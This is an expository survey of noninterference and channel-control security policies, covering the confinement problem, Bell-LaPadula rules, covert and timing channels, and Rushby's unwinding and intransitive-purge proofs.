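# Noninterference and channel-control security policies, and why they leave covert channels open on shared computers

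## Confinement, security domains and covert channels

Noninterference is a formal security policy for computers that several parties share. It requires that what one party does makes no difference to what another sees, unless the first has permission to influence the second. Channel control, which the computer scientist John Rushby formalised, extends the idea to systems where information may pass between two parties only through a named intermediary, such as an encryption device between a private network and a public one. Both policies are defined mathematically, so an engineer can try to prove that a design meets them. But the proof applies to a model of the machine, which often leaves out the real machine's caches, disks and clocks. Programs can use these to pass information that the policy forbids, and a path of this kind is called a covert channel. Covert channels have been a problem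 from the time-sharing mainframes of the 1970s to the graphics processors and language model services that strangers share today.

### The confinement problem

The confinement problem is older than both definitions. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on his own data. The service can harm him in two ways. It can do the job badly, which at least leaves him with the wrong answers as evidence, or it can pass his data to its owner, generally without his noticing. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot pass on the customer's data. "Arbitrary" means that the customer has not inspected the code and has to assume that it is trying to leak.

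Much of Lampson's note lists ways a service can leak data to its owner. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file, or send a message. It can also encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see. A less obvious method uses file locks. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so a service with permission only to read a file can hold it open to mean 1 and close it to mean 0. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files to signal "bit ready" and "bit received", the two programs can transfer a steady stream of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, which a program running beside it can detect as changes in the system's speed. That channel is noisy, but Lampson noted that codes from information theory can get a message through however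 small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Lampson considered it impractical to prevent leaks by total isolation, where a confined program calls no other program, because even an innocent program calls the operating system whenever it reads a file. He proposed letting a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and any others only if they are also confined. The operating system then has to block every channel it offers, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For channels such as the bill and the system load, he proposed masking. The customer decides in advance what goes into the channel, and the operating system makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or issuing pointless disk reads. If this wastes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity,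 the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

### Security domains and the rules of Bell and LaPadula

Lampson's story has two parties, but a real machine may have hundreds, so designers group programs into security domains, each of which the policy treats as one party. A domain might be a user, a single program, or a virtual machine that a cloud customer rents. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes the operating system's job as controlling communication between domains. The policy lists which domains may influence which others, and u ⇝ v means "u may influence v".

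Military classification policy shaped the early work. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) explains how the policy applies to paper documents. Each document has a sensitivity level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and may also have compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons. The level and compartments together form a label. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Secret with the nuclear compartment dominates confidential with no compartments. Neither it nor top secret with no compartments dominates the other, because the first has a lower level and the second lacks the nuclear compartment. A multilevel system holds information with several such labels on one machine, including some that not every user is cleared to see. In the arrow notation, u ⇝ v holds when v's label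 dominates u's.

Ordinary file permissions cannot enforce this. In an example from Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993), Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a confidential file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor works normally, but in the background it also copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Dick has done nothing wrong, and every permission check has passed. A program like this editor, which does its advertised job but also does something else, is called a Trojan horse.

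Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work that produced the best-known answer, a pair of rules that users cannot waive. Write λ for the label of a running program s or of a file o. In Sandhu's version:

- s may read o only if λ(s) dominates λ(o) ("no read up", or the simple security property);
- s may write o only if λ(o) dominates λ(s) ("no write down", or the *-property, pronounced "star-property").

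The ban on writing down applies to programs rather than people. It stops a word processor running at the secret level from saving an unclassified memo, but a user with a secret clearance can log in at the unclassified level to write it. She is trusted to keep secrets out of the memo, while her word processor is not. Suppose Tom and Dick hold secret clearances, the file is secret and Harry has no clearance. If Harry's editor runs at the secret level, any copy it makes must also be secret or higher, so Harry cannot read it. If it runs at the unclassified level, it cannot read the original.

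Harry can still get the data with a better editor. The editor, running at the secret level, takes up most of the machine's free memory to send a 1 and none to send a 0. Harry's own unclassified program then asks for a large block of memory, and reads a refusal as 1 and a grant as 0. Neither program has read up or written down. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalled meeting the same trick as a young researcher. He had just proved that an experimental operating system kernel satisfied the Bell and LaPadula model when the kernel's designer explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. Millen's proof was still correct, because the model's rules govern access to labelled objects and the amount of space left was not a labelled object.

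Labelling more parts of the system helps, but some of the things that need labels are easy to overlook. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, describes a leak through the model's own record of who has opened which files. A Trojan horse reads a secret file and encodes what it finds in its choice of which low-level files to open for reading. It then closes the secret file, lowers its own level (which the rules allow at that point), checks which low-level files it has open, and writes the secret where anyone can read it.

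### Covert channels and side channels

Lampson used "covert channel" narrowly, for channels such as a program's effect on system load, and put file locks in a separate class. Later writers widened the term to any flow of information through a mechanism not meant for communication. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) points out that the same path between two programs may be covert under a policy that separates them completely but allowed under one that lets the lower-level program send to the higher-level one.

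In this report, the sender and receiver in a covert channel cooperate. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) call them a Trojan and a spy in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. A side channel is the same kind of flow, but its sender is an unwitting victim, such as an encryption routine that reads different parts of memory depending on its key.

A cooperating sender is the worst case for a designer. A Trojan can choose the signal that shows up most clearly, keep to a timetable agreed with the spy, and add error-correcting codes. A side-channel attacker must rely on the traces the victim's ordinary work leaves, and must work out when to look and how to remove the noise. The best rate that a Trojan and a spy can reach through a piece of hardware is therefore an upper limit on what the same hardware can leak by accident. Closing the channel to them also closes it to an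 eavesdropper, but hardware with no known side channel may still let a Trojan and a spy communicate effectively.

Covert channels, however, need an insider, so many people have ranked them as the lesser threat. According to Millen, a spy must plant a Trojan horse, have it find the sensitive data, and leak them slowly to a second program running at the same time, all without setting off an alarm. He reports that when someone at a workshop asked whether anybody had really tried this, Bob Morris answered only "Yes", which is weak evidence. The Spectre attack, which became public in 2018, is better evidence. Processors start work on instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, and discard the results if it does not. Spectre manipulates this speculative execution so that fragments of an innocent program read a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache, which means that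 nobody has to plant a Trojan horse.

However, the worst case is not always the right one to design for. Ge and colleagues note that a virtual machine in a public cloud can usually communicate with the outside world. A Trojan inside it can send the data out over the network, so designers should focus on side channels in that setting.

### Storage, timing and resource channels

A storage channel is a covert channel in which the receiver gets information from the values it reads. *Defining Noninterference in the Temporal Logic of Actions* gives an example from Unix, which records when each file was last read. A secret-level program is allowed to read an unclassified file, and doing so updates the file's access time, which an unclassified program can see. The two programs can treat a changed time as 1 and an unchanged time as 0. The system could close this channel by not updating the access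 time when the reader's level differs from the file's.

The receiver of a timing channel measures how long something takes. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter on Multics, a time-sharing system with military-style controls. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes on a busy machine at MIT. Whatever Van Vleck typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a lost letter. The sender signalled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each read. A quick read meant the page was already in memory, so the sender had read it. Both programs only read public pages and the clock, which the rules allowed.

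Resource channels work through competition for a limited resource. In *Covert Channel Analysis*, an internal Multics bulletin, Loepere (1984) gives the example of a high-level process that either fills a disk or leaves room on it, while a low-level process asks for one more record and sees whether it gets it. He thought the exhaustion of a shared resource was by far the most common type of covert channel. The standard remedy is to give each party a fixed share, which wastes whatever the party does not use. A resource channel can be a storage channel, if the receiver looks for a refusal, as with a full disk, or a timing channel, if it looks for a delay, as with a busy processor or memory bus.

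Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, questioned the whole division between storage and timing channels because some channels have aspects of both. The standard example is the disk arm. Many disks serve waiting requests in an order that depends on the arm's position. The sender moves the arm by reading a block near one edge of the disk or the other. The receiver then requests two blocks, one on each side, and either times the replies or notes which comes first, which doesn't require a clock.

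Wray's objection looks right. Buckley and colleagues accept that the split between storage and timing channels describes how a channel is exploited more than any fundamental difference. Gligor concedes in his guide that there is no fundamental distinction in theory, and keeps the two terms only to match the official criteria. The terms have survived because it is easier to reason about values than about small variations in speed. But a proof that a system has no storage channels rules out only one way of reading a shared mechanism, and someone who can time the mechanism may still be able to read it.

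### Prime-and-probe

Prime-and-probe is the textbook way to read a shared cache. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor. It is part of the microarchitectural state, the hardware contents that affect how fast a program runs but not the results it gets. The processor divides main memory into short blocks called lines, and each line can go in only one small group of cache slots, called a set. The receiver first primes a set by filling it with its own lines, then waits while the other program runs. If that program uses memory belonging to the same set, its lines push out some of the receiver's. The receiver then probes the set by reading its own lines again and timing each read. A fast read means that the line is still there, and a slow one means that something has displaced it. A cooperating sender can use the set to mean 1 and leave it alone to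 mean 0. A victim leaks information unknowingly whenever the memory it uses depends on a secret. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) used such leaks to attack a standard cipher in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*. The two programs need not share any data. As *ZKCache* (2026) notes, the method reveals which set the other program used but not the exact address, and unrelated activity adds noise. The small first-level cache generally belongs to one processor core, so both programs have to run on that core to share it, while the large last-level cache can leak between cores.

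### State machines

To prove anything about a computer one needs a mathematical stand-in for it, and in this field that is usually a state machine. The state is everything the machine remembers at a given moment. When a user issues a command, the machine returns an output and moves to a new state, and the current state, the user and the command between them settle what both will be. Rushby writes this as two functions, where S is the set of states, U the users, C the commands and O the outputs:

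- next: S × U × C → S
- out: S × U × C → O

Users see only the outputs, never the state. A very simple machine of this kind is enough to show the memory trick. Its state is the number of free blocks, initially 10, and its only command is a request for n blocks, which the machine grants if at least n are free. The secret program requests 8 and gets them, leaving 2. Harry's program then requests 5 and is refused, but the machine would have granted that request if the secret program hadn't made its own.

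Bell and LaPadula put their conditions on states, requiring that no state the machine can reach give anyone a forbidden kind of access. They proved that if the starting state is secure and every step preserves security, then every reachable state is secure. Rushby saw little value in this result, the Basic Security Theorem. He cites John McLean, who had proved essentially the same theorem for a model with the *-property reversed, so that programs could move information only from higher levels to lower ones. The proof is an induction over steps that works for any property of states, so it cannot show that the rules capture secrecy. Noninterference instead defines security by outputs, requiring that Harry's outputs stay the same when the secret program's commands are deleted.

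Even then, the outputs have to include everything the receiver can observe. Landwehr had already noticed that a state machine changes state instantaneously, which tends to hide any channel that depends on how long the machine spends in a state. In Mullen's demonstration on Multics, the delay in reading a page carried the message, and the receiver got the same page contents whether or not the sender had already accessed the page. A state machine whose outputs are page contents therefore omits the delay.

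## Noninterference and how it is proved

### What access rules left out

The definition of noninterference comes from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). Goguen and Meseguer complained that the literature offered many "security models" without explaining what a security model was. They separated the policy, which sets out what a system must not allow, from the model, which describes what the system does. A policy is a set of noninterference assertions. Each assertion requires that what one group of users does, sometimes only with certain commands, has no effect on what a second group sees. The policy doesn't refer to files, labels or permission checks, so it can govern an operating system, a database or an office that runs on paper. Goguen and Meseguer also wanted to do without "trusted processes", the programs that a Bell and LaPadula system exempts from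 its rules, because they thought it safer to state exactly what each such program may do.

Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) identifies two weaknesses in access rules. One is that they describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism falls short. In *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, Ryan gives the example of a user with a low clearance who tries to create a file with the same name as an existing highly classified file. If the system refuses, the user learns that the classified file exists. The Bell and LaPadula rules govern reading and writing but don't define either word, so it is unclear whether the refusal breaks them.

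The other weakness is that a system can obey the rules and still be obviously insecure. McLean's reversed rules, from *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, had already cast doubt on that theorem. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) described System Z, which has only one type of action. When any program requests any kind of access to any file, System Z moves every program and file down to the lowest level and grants the request. Everyone can then read everything, but every state the system reaches is still secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, because nobody can read up or write down when only one level is in use. McLean argued that no definition based only on secure states can work, because the fault lies in the step from one state to the next.

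Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that the model was an abstraction to help designers and was never presented as covering every aspect of security. A designer who dislikes System Z can add tranquility, the rule that labels never change. This is a fair defence of a design tool, but the designer has to recognise that System Z is insecure before he thinks of adding the rule, and the model gives him no way to do so. McLean wanted an independent definition of security to check such models against, and noninterference can serve as one.

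### The machine, the purge and the test

Rushby's 1992 notation folds the user and the command into a single action. A machine has a set S of states with an initial state s₀, a set A of actions, a set O of outputs and a set D of security domains. Four functions describe how it works:

- step: S × A → S gives the next state;
- output: S × A → O gives the result that an action returns;
- run: S × A* → S applies a whole sequence of actions, one after another;
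- dom: A → D gives the domain that performs each action.

The function run is defined by run(s, Λ) = s and run(s, a ∘ α) = run(step(s, a), α), where Λ is the empty sequence and ∘ denotes joining. The policy ⇝ can be any relation on D that allows every domain to influence itself.

The purge of a sequence for an observer v keeps the actions of domains that may influence v and deletes the rest:

- purge(Λ, v) = Λ;
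- purge(a ∘ α, v) = a ∘ purge(α, v) if dom(a) ⇝ v, and purge(α, v) otherwise.

Now let test(α, a) be the output of action a after the machine has run α from its initial state, that is, output(run(s₀, α), a). The machine is secure for the policy if, for every sequence α and every action a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a).

Rushby suggests thinking of the action a as an experiment that its domain performs to find out something about α. The machine is secure if no experiment can distinguish α from its purged version.

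Suppose a machine has two domains, H and L, with one register each, h and l, both starting at 0. The policy lets L influence H but does not let H influence L. H's action incH adds 1 to h, and L's action incL adds 1 to l. Both return only "done". H's action readH returns the value of h, L's action readL returns the value of l, and neither changes anything. Let α be the sequence incH, incL, incH, incL, incH. Then purge(α, L) is the sequence incL, incL. The two runs go as follows.

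| Action in α | h, l in the full run | h, l in the purged run |
|---|---|---|
| incH | 1, 0 | 0, 0 (deleted) |
| incL | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| incH | 2, 1 | 0, 1 (deleted) |
| incL | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| incH | 3, 2 | 0, 2 (deleted) |

If L now performs readL, it gets 2 in both runs, as the definition requires. H's experiments pass trivially because L may influence H, so purge(α, H) is α.

Suppose a programmer gives H a faulty action, copy, which writes the value of h into l. After incH, incL, incH, copy, both registers hold 2 and readL returns 2. The purged sequence is a single incL, after which readL returns 1. The outputs differ, and one such difference is enough to show that the machine is not secure. The shorter sequence incH, incL, copy does not reveal the fault, because both registers hold 1 when H copies, so readL returns 1 with or without H's actions. Matching outputs on any number of tested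 sequences therefore do not prove that a machine is secure.

*Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) gives an equivalent definition that may be easier to picture. If two sequences have the same purge for an observer, the observer must see the same thing after both. L therefore cannot tell whether H has acted three times, a million times or not at all.

The memory trick violates the definition because purging the secret program's request changes the answer to Harry's request. System Z also violates it, because H can write a secret into a file, and L can then ask for access and read it. L would read something different if H had written nothing.

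The definition is stricter than secrecy requires in one respect. Ryan points out that it rules out any causal effect of H on what L sees, even one that gives L no information. If H's message reaches L under strong encryption, changing the message changes the ciphertext, so the system fails the test even though L may learn nothing.

In other respects it is looser than it looks. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists three implicit assumptions: the initial state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only from outputs. The first matters because both runs start from the same state. If h held a secret key from the start and none of H's actions changed it, the machine would pass even if L could read the key, because L would get the same answer in both runs. *Noninterference specifications for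 secure systems*, by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, describes a variant called nonleakage, which covers stored data by comparing the same actions from two different starting states. The third assumption excludes anything users could learn by timing the machine. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside user authentication and secrets that a user could work out by combining facts he is allowed to know.

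### Unwinding

Nobody can check the definition sequence by sequence. The example's four correct actions alone form about a trillion sequences of length 20, and sequences can be arbitrarily long. An auditor also cannot find a violation in the log of a single run. L reading 2 is a leak only if L would have read something else without H's actions, and the log does not show what L would have read then.

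Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, introduced a technique called unwinding, which replaces the claim about sequences with conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version, the person doing the proof first chooses, for each domain u, an equivalence relation between states. It represents u's view of the machine, and s ~ᵤ t means that s and t look the same to u. In the example, two states look the same to L if they have the same l, whatever h is. Three conditions must then hold for all states s and t, every action a and every domain u:

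- Output consistency: if s ~ᵤ t and dom(a) = u, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- Step consistency: if s ~ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a).
- Local respect for the policy: if dom(a) may not influence u, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a).

The first condition requires that u get the same results in any two states that look the same to it. The second requires that two such states still look the same to u after the same action is taken in both. The third requires that an action by a domain forbidden to interfere with u leave the state looking the same to u.

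Each condition rules out a fault that the other two allow. Suppose L has an action, peek, that returns h and changes nothing. Peek violates only output consistency, because L gets different answers in states that should look the same to it. If L instead has an action, fetch, that copies h into l, only step consistency fails. The states h = 2, l = 1 and h = 3, l = 1 look the same to L, but fetch takes them to l = 2 and l = 3. If H has an action, reset, that sets l to 0, only local respect fails. Step consistency holds because the result is the same whatever h contains, but H can still send L a bit by resetting l or leaving it alone.

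A real system has a fault similar to the last one. Komodo is a verified monitor that protects programs, in sealed areas of memory called enclaves, from the operating system. Nelson and colleagues found that its integrity guarantee amounts to step consistency for the enclave. This stops the operating system from overwriting an enclave's memory with data that the enclave cannot observe, but not from filling the memory with zeros. The specification of a later port of Komodo includes local respect, which rules out zeroing the memory.

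The unwinding theorem is that a machine that meets all three conditions is secure. To prove it, imagine two copies of the machine in states that look the same to u. One copy runs the full sequence α and the other runs purge(α, u). The claim is that they still look the same to u at the end:

if s ~ᵤ t, then run(s, α) ~ᵤ run(t, purge(α, u)).

The proof is by induction on the length of α. If α is empty, neither copy moves, so they still look the same to u. Otherwise, α has a first action, a. If dom(a) ⇝ u, the purge keeps a and both copies perform it, and by step consistency they still look the same to u. If dom(a) may not influence u, the purge deletes a and only the first copy performs it. By local respect, that copy looks to u just as it did before, so it still looks the same as the second copy. In both cases, the remaining sequence is shorter and the copies are in states that look the same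 to u, so the induction hypothesis applies. Two copies that both start at s₀ therefore finish in states that look the same to u. By output consistency, u's next action returns the same result in each, which is the definition of security.

The amount of work now depends on how many kinds of action there are, not on how long the machine runs. For an operating system kernel, an engineer proves the conditions for each system call with a general argument that covers every state, and a proof assistant checks the reasoning. A new system call needs new proofs only for itself, provided the views don't change. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, lists machine-checked proofs about information flow for several systems, including the seL4 kernel, a model of the KVM hypervisor and a small kernel for ARM processors. Nelson and colleagues compared eleven specifications of verified systems. Five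 use conditions on single steps as the definition of security itself, while others, such as that of the NiStar kernel, define security over sequences of steps and use the single-step conditions to prove it.

In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used step-by-step checks on the message-passing part of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. They found that two covert channels known from the single-core version of the standard also exist in the multicore version. They illustrate the problem with a simplified kernel in which thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, but thread 2 may not influence thread 1. If thread 2's message queue is full, the kernel returns an error to thread 1. Thread 2 can therefore signal thread 1 by emptying its queue or leaving it full.

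The kernel also counts the attempts to send to each thread. It adds 1 to the count before it checks whether the policy allows the message, and subtracts 1 if the policy forbids it. Thread 1, running on another processor, can read its count partway through the call and learn that thread 2 has tried to send to it. This leak does not show up in a proof that treats the whole call as a single step, because a forbidden attempt leaves the count unchanged once the call ends.

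### Choosing the view

Much of the skill in an unwinding proof is in choosing the relation ~ᵤ, and a useful relation falls between two extremes. If all states look the same to L, step consistency and local respect hold automatically, but output consistency fails as soon as L can read anything that varies. If only identical states look the same to L, output consistency and step consistency hold automatically, but local respect fails as soon as H changes anything.

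Rushby proved that every secure machine has a relation satisfying all three conditions. Let s ~ᵤ t mean that after any further sequence of actions, any action of u's gives the same output whether the machine started from s or from t. Output consistency is the case where the sequence is empty. Step consistency holds because an action followed by a further sequence is itself a further sequence. For local respect, suppose the machine has reached s and a domain that may not interfere with u then performs a. Because the machine is secure and the purge would delete a, u's later outputs are the same whether or not a took place.

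An engineer who cannot complete an unwinding proof for a secure machine has chosen the wrong view. Rushby's construction gives her little help in finding the right one, because it refers to every possible future, which is what unwinding was meant to avoid. The guarantee that a suitable view exists also holds only in certain settings. *The Generic Unwinding Theorem for CSP Noninterference Security* gives similar conditions for concurrent processes, which may behave nondeterministically, and proves that at least one secure process has no suitable views.

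A bad choice of view can't make an insecure machine satisfy the unwinding theorem's conditions, because the definition of security refers only to outputs. A bad view becomes dangerous when designers drop the outputs and treat the view itself as what a domain can observe, as Nelson and colleagues found in seL4 and Komodo. Output consistency then holds automatically, and the proof still succeeds if the view omits something an attacker can see. Somebody therefore has to audit the view by hand, which Nelson and colleagues note can be difficult.

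### When access rules are enough

Rushby also used unwinding to work out when access rules do guarantee noninterference. He divides the state into named storage locations, each with a value. For each domain u, observe(u) is the set of locations that u may read and alter(u) the set that it may change. The component that enforces these permissions is the reference monitor, and Rushby makes three assumptions about it:

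- the output of an action depends only on locations that its domain may observe;
- if an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that its domain may observe;
- an action changes only locations that its domain may alter.

The second assumption needs its "if" because a domain may have permission to change a location that it cannot read. When the domain's action does not change that location, the value there can differ between two states that look the same to the domain. Without the "if", that difference would wrongly count as a leak.

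The permissions must also fit the policy, in two ways:

- if u ⇝ v, then v may observe everything that u may observe;
- if u may alter a location that v may observe, then u ⇝ v.

A machine that satisfies all five conditions is secure. In the proof, two states look the same to u if they agree on every location in observe(u). The first assumption about the monitor is then output consistency. For local respect, suppose an action changes a location that u can observe. The action's domain must have had permission to alter that location, so by the second fitting condition the domain may influence u. For step consistency, suppose two states look the same to u and an action changes a location that u can observe. The action's domain may influence u, so by the first fitting condition u can observe everything that the domain can. The two states therefore look the same to the domain, and the action writes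 the same value in both.

The Bell and LaPadula rules are a special case. Each location has a label, "no read up" limits what a domain may observe, and "no write down" limits what it may alter. Both fitting conditions follow, so the two rules enforce noninterference, provided that the monitor meets the three assumptions and that labels and permissions never change. A rule that swaps the meanings of reading and writing breaks the assumptions, and System Z changes the labels. For systems where commands can change permissions, Rushby recommends checking each of those commands directly against the unwinding conditions.

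The memory trick breaks the rules once the number of free blocks counts as a location. The answer to Harry's request depends on that number, so by the first assumption Harry observes it. The secret program's request changes the number, so the secret program must have permission to alter it. The fitting conditions then require the policy to let the secret program influence Harry, which it forbids. No label for the free-block count would satisfy both rules.

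### Transitive policies and multilevel security

A policy is transitive if u ⇝ w holds whenever u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w do. Every multilevel policy is transitive, because dominance between labels is. Rushby proved the converse, that every transitive policy can be expressed as a multilevel one, a result Dorothy Denning had found in essentially the same form in 1976. In the conversion, two domains belong to the same class if each may influence the other, and each class gets its own label. One class's label dominates another's if a domain in the second class may influence a domain in the first.

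Suppose that three customers share a machine and may not influence each other, but all may write to a logging service, which sends nothing back. This is a multilevel policy with four labels, even though it involves no military secrets. The logging service's label dominates the other three, and no customer's label dominates another's. An engineer can therefore use the Bell and LaPadula rules to enforce any transitive policy, if the reference monitor meets the assumptions.

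The purge gives no sensible meaning to policies that are not transitive. Suppose that A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly. For C, the purge deletes all of A's actions, including those whose results B is supposed to pass on. If B is an encryption device that sends C the ciphertext of A's messages, the device's correct operation makes the system fail the test.

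## Channel control and flows through an intermediary

### The encryption controller and the downgrader

The encryption device is Rushby's main example of channel control. It sits between a private computer and a public network, and it has four parts. Messages arrive in plaintext at Red. Red sends the body of each message to Crypto, which encrypts it. Red sends the header to Bypass, which leaves it in plaintext because the network's switches have to read it. Black joins the header to the encrypted body and sends both out. The policy has four arrows:

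- Red ⇝ Crypto
- Red ⇝ Bypass
- Crypto ⇝ Black
- Bypass ⇝ Black

Each domain may also influence itself, and the policy allows nothing else. In particular, Red may not influence Black directly.

Rushby's other example adds a trusted domain called the Downgrader to the multilevel policy. Information can flow up freely from Unclassified to Top Secret, but it can come down only through the Downgrader. Top Secret may influence the Downgrader, which may influence Confidential, but Top Secret may not influence Confidential directly.

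Plain noninterference cannot express either policy. If Red may not influence Black, a working controller fails the test, because the purge deletes all of Red's actions. If Red may influence Black, the purge keeps all of them, and the device passes even if Red has a direct wire to Black.

Rushby looked for another sensible reading of a policy in which A may influence B, and B may influence C, but A may not influence C. The only one he found splits B into two isolated halves, with A influencing the first and the second influencing C. This satisfies the definition, but A's information never reaches C, and listing the halves as two domains would be clearer and would make the policy transitive. Goguen and Meseguer suggested in 1982 that intransitive policies could specify channel control, but by 1984 they had recognised that their method didn't work and were proposing extensions.

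### Separate boxes on one processor

Rushby had already described the controller in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). He began with the problem of trusted processes, which are programs exempt from the Bell and LaPadula rules. A printer spooler, for example, runs at the highest level so that it can read every file waiting to be printed. It should delete each file after printing it, but deleting an unclassified file counts as writing down, which the rules forbid, so designers exempt the spooler. A proof about the operating system's kernel is then not enough to show that the system is secure, and no model at the time specified what engineers should prove about the exempt programs.

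The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up went straight through, while a human officer had to approve each message going down. Its designers built it on KSOS, a kernel that enforced the multilevel policy and so forbade all downward messages. Half of the Guard's job therefore fell to trusted processes designed to bypass the kernel's restrictions, and verifying them took far more effort than planned.

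Rushby proposed that designers imagine each part of a system in its own box, connected to the others only by the wires in the diagram. Red and Black must communicate, so designers need only ask which channels they can use. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor by giving each part what looks like a private machine and providing only the listed channels. The kernel does not use classification levels, and no part needs an exemption from its rules.

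The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, had built such a kernel for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It did so little that it took up only about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each part a fixed region of memory and let each part run until that part yielded the processor. It also banned devices from transferring data directly to and from memory, because those transfers bypass the hardware's memory protection.

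Rushby suggested cutting the permitted channels to prove that a separation kernel provides no others. Suppose A sends data to B by writing to a shared object X, which B reads. The engineer replaces X with a new object X1 wherever A uses it, and with another object X2 wherever B uses it. If A and B are now completely isolated, X must have been the only channel between them. Complete isolation is easier to prove than the presence of some channels and the absence of all others. For example, an operation performed for Red must change Red's part of the machine exactly as it would on a private machine, and must leave everyone else's part unchanged.

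In his 1992 report, Rushby acknowledged that Jeremy Jacob had since found a subtle flaw in the wire-cutting argument, although the method for proving complete isolation remained valid with minor corrections. The approach also offered a way to verify channel control without defining what a system with its wires intact should guarantee, and repairing the proof would not supply that definition.

### Which actions to delete

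Haigh and Young gave the definition in 1986 and published a more polished version in 1987, under the name "multidomain security". They saw that whether an action may affect an observer depends on what happens afterwards. Red's information can reach Black by a permitted route only if Crypto or Bypass acts after Red does. The purge should therefore delete one of Red's actions only if neither intermediary acts after it.

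Haigh and Young described the function that picks out these actions only informally. Rushby defined it exactly. For a sequence α and an observer u, sources(α, u) contains u itself and every domain whose influence could reach u during α through a chain of permitted steps:

- sources(Λ, u) = {u};
- sources(a ∘ α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)} if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u), and sources(α, u) otherwise.

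The new purge, called ipurge for "intransitive purge", keeps an action if its domain is among the sources for the part of the sequence that begins with that action:

- ipurge(Λ, u) = Λ;
- ipurge(a ∘ α, u) = a ∘ ipurge(α, u) if dom(a) is in sources(a ∘ α, u), and ipurge(α, u) otherwise.

Let r be the action by which Red hands a message body to Crypto, and c the action by which Crypto encrypts whatever it holds and passes the result to Black. For the sequence r, c with Black as the observer, the calculation works backward from the end, where the only source is Black. Crypto may influence Black, so c adds Crypto to the sources. Red may influence Crypto, so r adds Red. Both actions come from sources, so ipurge keeps them.

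If the order is reversed to c, r, Red acts last. At that point the only source is Black, which Red may not influence, so ipurge deletes r. Crypto may influence Black, so ipurge keeps c. The table adds a third sequence, in which Red acts again after Crypto.

| Sequence | Plain purge for Black | Sources for Black | ipurge for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, c | c | Black, Crypto, Red | r, c |
| c, r | c | Black, Crypto | c |
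| r, c, r | c | Black, Crypto, Red | r, c |

In the third sequence, Red is a source for the sequence as a whole, but ipurge still deletes Red's second action. It checks that action against the sequence from that point on, and Crypto does not act again.

The definition of security is the old one with ipurge in place of purge:

test(α, a) = test(ipurge(α, dom(a)), a).

A working controller satisfies the policy. Black may see the encrypted message after r, c because ipurge keeps r in the run that Black's result must match. A controller with a secret wire from Red to Black violates the policy, because after r alone Black sees something that disappears when ipurge deletes r.

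For a transitive policy, the two purges remove the same actions. If a chain of permitted steps leads from Red to Black, transitivity allows Red to influence Black directly, so the plain purge also keeps Red's actions. Rushby therefore regarded the intransitive definition as the general one and the original as a special case that researchers happened to find first.

### Weak step consistency

Two of the three unwinding conditions, output consistency and local respect, carry over unchanged, but step consistency fails even for a controller that is working properly. Suppose Black can see only its own output buffer, and two states have the same output buffer but different messages waiting in Crypto. The states look the same to Black at first, but they look different after Crypto performs c, because Black then holds a different ciphertext in each.

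Adding Crypto's waiting message to Black's view restores step consistency but breaks local respect. Red's action r changes the waiting message, so r now changes what Black sees, even though the policy does not allow Red to influence Black.

Rushby's solution was to demand less. Weak step consistency applies only to pairs of states that also look the same to the domain performing the action:

if s ~ᵤ t and s ~_dom(a) t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a).

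What u sees after an action may now depend on what u and the acting domain could see before it. For example, when Crypto acts, Black's new ciphertext may depend on the message that Crypto held, but it must not depend on anything that neither Black nor Crypto could see.

A machine with output consistency, weak step consistency and local respect is secure in the ipurge sense. This result is the intransitive unwinding theorem, and its proof again runs two copies of the machine, one on α and the other on ipurge(α, u). At each step, the copies must look the same to every domain in sources(β, u), where β is the part of α still to come, whereas the proof for a plain policy only needed them to look the same to u.

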